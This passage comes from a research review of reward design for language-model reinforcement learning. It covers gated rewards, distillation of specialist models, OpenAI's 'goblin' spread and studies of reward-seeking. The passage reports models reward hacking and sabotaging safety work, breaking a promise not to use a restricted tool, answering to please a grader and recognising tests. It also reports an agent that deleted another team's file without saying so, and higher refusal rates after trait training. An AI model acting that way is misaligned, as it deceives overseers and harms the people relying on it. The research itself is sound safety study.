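GRPO works with almost any auxiliary weight below the primary one when prompts are easy. On hard prompts, the auxiliary weight must be lower than the formula allows, because the auxiliary reward has its full effect in groups with no correct answer.

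The researchers also found this problem when they trained language models. They rewarded a model for a right answer, with a weight of 0.9, and for any negative final answer, with a weight of 0.1, although the right answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to solve the problems, and its pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four answers is right) was 0.616. With the same weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a negative answer 99.9% of the time and had a pass@4 of 0.040. This fits the formula, since problems are harder for a smaller model. The smaller model eventually did the same with every weight they tried for negative answers, from 0.1 to 0.5.

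### Brevity that counts only for right answers

Their remedy, trust-anchored gating, pays the auxiliary reward only when the answer earns the primary one:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, a long right answer earns 0.5, a short right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. These rewards are half the totals under Liu, Dong and colleagues' rule, which gives the length point only to right answers. GRPO's normalization removes the factor of two, making the two rules equivalent. Li and colleagues prove that, in the two-choice model, GRPO's average update with this reward leads to real attempts from any starting point, as long as those attempts sometimes succeed.

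The main test used Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer and a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table compares the reward each rule gives with the results on about 1,500 new problems.

| Rule | Wrong, short | Right, long | Right, short | Pass@4 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of the two rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.220 | 9 |
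| Lower of the two rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated on correctness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.581 | 175 |

When the rewards were averaged, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave nearly the same result, with a pass@4 of 0.213. With the gate, answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, but pass@4 was about 5 points lower. A third of the gated model's answers were both correct and short, compared with 12% for the model trained only on correctness.

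Taking the lower of the two rewards fails even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer, probably because it also gives none for a long right one. Before training, only 0.3% of the model's answers were both right and short, so it had almost no rewarded solutions to learn from, and a lucky guess earned as much reward as a short proof. A rule therefore has to reward long solutions that a model can later learn to shorten, as well as withhold credit for brevity alone.

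Leaving out the auxiliary reward at random doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues adapted rubric dropout, from the previous section, by leaving out the brevity reward for half the groups. The 4-billion-parameter model reached only 40% of the accuracy it had when trained on the correctness reward alone.

They also tested MO-GRPO, a 2026 method that adds separately normalized scores as GDPO does but doesn't rescale them across the batch. It scored 0.217, no better than a plain sum. This seems to contradict Liu, Dong and colleagues' results, but the two experiments used very different length limits. Many correct solutions fit within 4,000 tokens, and far fewer fit within 200. In the two-choice model, normalizing each score separately can preserve real attempts when enough answers earn both rewards. With a 90% success rate and groups of eight, training favors the easy route when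 $\eta$ is below 0.18.

### Limits of the model and the gate

The theorem covers one prompt, three possible actions and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Real models share their parameters across prompts and can write answers between a guess and a full attempt. The analysis follows the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty. It describes where training ends up, which can take many updates to reach. In one simulation with a 50% success rate and 80% of answers earning both rewards, the easy route needed about a million updates to take over, and ordinary training would have stopped long before then.

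In the language model experiments, sums of rewards also failed on Llama models, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and on programming tasks that rewarded fast code. A small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one stopped the model from learning. But the auxiliary rewards were artificial and very easy to earn. A learned score for tone or helpfulness would be harder to satisfy every time, so it might take over more slowly or only partially.

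The gate also depends on having a suitable primary reward. If the developer isn't sure which to choose, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that a shortcut tends to be text the original model would almost never write. In their experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 3 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test always selected correctness. They acknowledge that a reward could move the policy very little and still be bad.

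In ordinary conversation, there may be no single criterion to put first. A kind answer to a grieving user isn't right or wrong the way an answer to a math problem is. OpenAI did have a primary reward for GPT-4o, and could in principle have counted a thumbs-up only when that reward was high enough. Whether this would have prevented the sycophancy depends on how reliably the primary reward gave sycophantic answers low scores.

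### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can avoid adding some rewards together by training a specialist model for each group of tasks, then merging the specialists into one. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes this as a common choice when it is hard to improve a leading model on everything at once.

One way to merge them is on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as the teacher by giving its own probability for each token the student chose. In the formula from the blog *Vibe Research*, token $t$ gets the advantage

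$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +1.39. If the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −2.30. The student therefore gets a separate signal for every token, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward per answer. A coding prompt goes to the coding specialist, so the developer never has to decide how many points of tone are worth a passed test.

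Moonshot AI appears to have used this approach for Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to third-party notes, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, Moonshot trained nine specialists after SFT, one for each combination of the three domains and effort levels, and then distilled them into a single model. K3 performs very well, but Moonshot also changed the architecture and training data, so its scores don't show how much merging the specialists helped.

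Reflection trained a separate safety and alignment model from the same starting checkpoint as Beam's main model, then combined the two through distillation, Help Net Security reports. Reflection therefore didn't have to balance safety scores against coding scores during reinforcement learning. As of early October 2026, it had not published Beam's safety results, which it planned to release with the model's weights.

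Merging only postpones the choice of weights when a prompt falls into two domains, such as a request for code that could be used in an attack. Suppose the student learns from several teachers $\pi_i$ on the same prompt by minimizing $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$, with weights that add up to 1. The best student is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. If each teacher is the best policy for its own reward $r_i$, by the formula from the first section, with the same reference model and $\beta$, then

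$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

This is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Sending each prompt to a single teacher avoids the sum, but then someone has to choose the teacher.

Another way to merge specialists is to average their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

Li and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues that averages the parameters of policies fine-tuned on separate rewards. A developer can then try different weights without training again, which takes much less compute than a new reinforcement learning run for every setting. For small changes from a shared starting model, averaging parameters roughly averages the log-probabilities, so it gives about the same policy as the formula above. For larger changes that approximation can fail, and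 the averaged model may be worse than any of the separately fine-tuned policies.

Specialists can also lose skills outside their own domain. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* distinguishes specialists from outside generalist teachers, which are often better than the student both at the task being taught and at others. Such a teacher can help on prompts that don't fit any one domain, but a leading model may have no stronger generalist to learn from.

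## Behaviour the scores were not meant to teach (2025–2026)

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training a specialist can damage skills outside its specialty, and rewarding one kind of answer can change the model's behavior on prompts where nobody applied that reward.

The policy gradient shows how. Suppose a training step of size $\alpha$ rewards completion $y$ to prompt $x$, which has an advantage of $A$. If the step is small, the log-probability of another completion $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by about

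$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \alpha\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

The dot product is large when the same parameter changes would make both completions more likely. The developer sets $A$ through the reward, but the dot product depends on how the network represents the two texts, which nobody chooses.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the log-odds of using an unusual word be $b + c$ when the system prompt asks for a playful style and $b$ when it doesn't. Training with the playful prompt raises both parameters equally, because both contribute equally to the word's log-odds. If the log-odds rise by 2 with the prompt, they rise by 1 without it. The odds are then 7.4 times what they were before training with the prompt present and 2.7 times without it, even though the word was rewarded only when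 the prompt was present.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise didn't look alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

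Most of the mentions came in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt explains part of this difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, but even a small difference could have been enough, because a trait keeps spreading as long as completions with it tend to score better. This happened with answer length in earlier experiments.

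OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In the two-parameter model, this would mean that almost all of the change went into $b$, the parameter that both kinds of prompt share.

SFT on model-written answers then helped carry the habit from one model to the next. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

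A KL penalty can't stop this loop if each new reference model has already learned the habit. Suppose answers with goblins score 0.02 higher than answers without them, and the developer uses InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02. The best policy multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.7. If the developer fine-tunes the next model on that policy's outputs and uses it as the new reference, the next round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. Three rounds would take goblins from one answer in 1,000 to about one in 50.

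OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI doesn't report a training run that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so some other change might have increased the creature words both with and without the prompt. But the audit of the reward, the concentration of those words in Nerdy responses and the SFT data all support OpenAI's explanation. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for "goblin", whereas no such word would reveal that a reward had made a model slightly overconfident.

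### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

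That experiment used SFT on examples chosen for being bad. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that picked up bad behavior by reward hacking in production-style reinforcement learning. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic researchers first trained models on text containing facts about reward hacks, then ran reinforcement learning in environments with graders that the models could exploit. The models reliably learned to exploit the graders, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

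The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the other misconduct, since reinforcement learning in general would not explain why it appeared at just that point. But the models had read about the hacks beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model cheats than of how often models find exploits on their own.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports generalisation across a smaller change in subject matter, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Fine-tuning on hacks that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would cause serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where hacking required evading oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably helped the behaviour transfer.

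Anthropic found that it could reduce the spread by telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, a method researchers call inoculation prompting. It works even though the model still learns from nearly the same outputs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by asking what sort of character would give a particular output in response to a particular prompt. Writing insecure code when nobody asked for it suggests malice or incompetence, but writing it at the user's request suggests only that the character follows instructions.

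Bayes' rule gives a rough version of this argument. If a character $c$ has prior probability $P(c)$ and would write $y$ with probability $\pi_c(y \mid x)$, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c)\,\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,\pi_{c'}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose there is a 1% probability that the assistant is a saboteur and a 99% probability that it is a conscientious helper. When nobody asks for insecure code, the saboteur writes it half the time, and the helper writes it by accident 1% of the time. One insecure program raises the saboteur's probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user requests insecure code and both characters would comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1% however many examples there are. Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows how a model can learn different things from the same output after different prompts.

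Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an explanation that doesn't involve characters. When a grader rewards an exploit that the developer forbids, training pushes the model away from what the developer intends. Permitting the exploit, as inoculation does, brings the intended and rewarded behaviours closer together. They also note that inoculation works only partially and can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

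A developer also has to expect an exploit, at least in general terms, before permitting it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes preparing for the case where a flawed reward teaches bad motives anyway. The developer would try to make a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking the most likely result.

### Spreading good behavior

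Rewarding bad behavior in one area can make a model worse in others, so Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behavior might make it better. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and used a language model to write conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which requires a firmware update while most of the robots are working. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. For the firmware request, a good answer had to give the lowest-risk plan that would work and state the remaining risk plainly.

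The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a baseline that used the same compute but only the ordinary mix. They also changed the 5% in three other ways.

| What filled the 5% | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| All traits in all domains | Better on 44 of 53 other evaluations |
| Health conversations only | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
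| All domains except health and science | Better across 10 health and mental-health evaluations |
| All traits and domains, but rewarded for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

In the main comparison, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations. The health-only model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the baseline, although none of the added conversations were about code.

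The last row is the most informative because that model trained on the same conversations with a different reward. Rewarding the traits produced seven significant improvements on the same 10 evaluations. The gains therefore came from what the graders rewarded, not just from exposure to difficult ethical situations.

Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

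Another possibility is that the model learned to recognize tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production use, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 was therefore about 11.5 points. The gap could exist because the model behaves best when a prompt looks like a test, or because the baseline had less room to improve on ordinary requests.

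The results also include a 7.1-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Conversations about honesty and caution seem unlikely to teach a model that much about fixing software. The error bars cover variation among test samples but not among training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gains. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because the three models rewarded for good traits improved while the one rewarded for general helpfulness didn't.

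The researchers then tried to undo the training. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models equally. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model got worse at health questions but lost only 0.07 points on a set of general alignment questions, compared with 0.46 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. This resistance might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

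### Teaching the reasons

Good behavior doesn't always spread this easily. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training data came from ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools. This had worked for models that people mostly chatted with, but it wasn't enough when Claude acted as an agent. When Anthropic repeated a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, harmful behavior on its test for agents fell only slightly and stopped falling early in training.

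Anthropic responded by teaching the reasons for good conduct as well as showing examples of it. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, training on documents that explained why an agent should behave a certain way improved behavior in new situations more than training on demonstrations alone. Some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's trait-trained model did improve on a test of deceptive tool use, even though its added training didn't target tools. The results may differ because OpenAI wrote its conversations around conflicts that agents also face, such as pressure to cut corners. Rewarding answers that people like in ordinary chat may teach a model little about such conflicts. OpenAI's helpfulness control is consistent with this explanation, since it used the same conversations without rewarding good conduct and did not improve. But the companies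 used different models and tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, nobody had directly compared the two approaches.

### What a reward leaves behind

These experiments show that rewards have wide effects, but researchers explain those effects in three ways. A reward may reinforce habits, select a character, or teach a model to do whatever its grader seems to reward. These explanations predict different behavior once training ends.

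A model can consistently earn high rewards without representing the idea of reward at all, a point Højmark and colleagues credit to Turner (2022). This fits the mathematics of the policy gradient, in which the reward only scales the update. The reward doesn't need to be in the model's input, and the update makes whatever computation produced the rewarded text more likely to run again.

The goblins are the best evidence for this view. A model optimizing for the Nerdy grader's score would have had no reason to mention goblins to everyone else. In an older example, researchers rewarded a system for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

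The view explains emergent misalignment less well. A habit of writing insecure code might spread to other programs, but it isn't clear why that habit would lead a model to talk about taking over the world.

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. This explains why training a model to write insecure code can also lead it to make threats, since someone who secretly adds vulnerabilities to other people's programs is more likely than average to wish them harm.

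The researchers also offer evidence that is harder to explain as habit. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 19th century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of this. Researchers have also found features inside the networks that are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening those features makes the Assistant behave the same way.

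The theory can be too flexible, because almost any combination of traits fits some imaginable character, and it is easier to name that character after seeing the results. The goblins fit the theory if training made the Assistant more whimsical in general, but then other signs of whimsy should have spread too. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely the theory explains an assistant's behavior.

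Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied whether models learn to be **reward-seeking**. By their definition, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that affects the model's behavior. The grader could be a reward model in training, an evaluation or a monitor on the finished product.

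Such a model is hard to spot because it acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Reading its reasoning helps only sometimes. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In targeted tests, two such versions discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so they sometimes did so without stating any reasoning about graders.

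### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure reward-seeking without relying on stated reasoning, the researchers changed the model's beliefs and watched what it did:

1. Write a large set of synthetic documents, such as news articles and papers, saying that the grader rewards one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
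3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they show the behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, write the measure as

$$\text{Grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is the behavior, $G_f$ means that the documents say the grader rewards it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that they say the developer prefers the opposite. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near 0, one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100.

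If the documents described only the grader's preference for a certain style of code, a model might use that style because it inferred that users preferred it too, or because the documents kept mentioning it. Giving the grader and the developer conflicting preferences makes those explanations less likely.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during reinforcement learning.

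The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it was given any of the documents. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior a great deal, but telling it that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed it. One reading is that the model already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favor of the grader also tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

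To check the method, the researchers applied it to models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy's largest gap was for the party it had been trained to favor. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly changed much less.

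This is strong evidence that some models follow their graders and that reinforcement learning can make them do it more. It is weaker evidence about the chat models people use, because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training. The method also can't show whether a model treats approval as the goal or, for example, as a way to avoid being changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is one of several closely related things a model might pursue, and that the risks differ among them.

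### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions in some situations.

| Test | Habits | Characters | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents reverse what the grader is said to reward | Little change | Little change, unless the documents also change the Assistant's character | Behavior reverses |
| The training prompt permits an exploit | The exploit becomes a habit anyway | Less spread to other misconduct | The model uses exploits where it expects the grader to approve |
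| The model has reason to believe nobody is grading | Behavior continues | Behavior continues | Behavior may change |

The o3 results support the reward-seeking explanation on the first test, while the inoculation prompting results support the character explanation on the second. These results are compatible because one model can have habits, a character and a tendency to follow graders. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model might rely on habits in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. The Assistant could also be a character who mainly wants to please whoever is grading.

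The overlap makes OpenAI's trait training harder to interpret. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty and acted honestly on the tests for that reason. Ordinary evaluations can't easily distinguish the two, because either model would score well. A more useful experiment would give the trait-trained model documents saying that graders now reward confident bluffing but developers still want honesty. If the model stayed honest, training would have changed more than its expectations about graders.

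The same problem affects attempts to fix a reward-seeking model. A developer who penalizes a broken promise may teach the model only that this grader marks down broken promises. The model would then improve only in situations where it expects similar grading.

### Cheating rates and complaints in late 2026

Newer models cheat at very different rates. On December 1, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte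 file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines rates from the tracker with others that UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays from TechCrunch.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
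| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps the questions private so developers can't train on them. It also does private evaluations for AI companies, but has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. The benchmark aims to measure every major model, so it probably covered OpenAI's. If so, they cheated at least 39% of the time. According to Gray Swan's press release, however, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rates below 10%. A low rate on one benchmark doesn't show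 that a model rarely cheats in general.

Users' impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra are also less favorable than its 0.8% would suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and he warns users about reward hacking. The staff of Every, a company that tests new models on its own work, said nobody on the team loved it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". Other users praised Astra, especially for mathematics and for narrow tasks assigned by another model. One blogger collected these reactions, and they are not a representative survey.

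The complaints and the low cheating rate could both be accurate. An answer can be padded with points that a model grader tends to reward and still break no rule, so Gray Swan wouldn't count it as cheating. Such padding would be ordinary over-optimization, and could as easily be a habit as an attempt to please a grader. A reward-seeking model could also do well on a cheating test by recognizing that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar when they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt stating the conflicting preferences of graders and users. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code the way the user wanted.

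Running their document-based experiment on Astra would help decide between these explanations. If Astra's answers changed when only its beliefs about the grader changed, the complaints would be about more than style.
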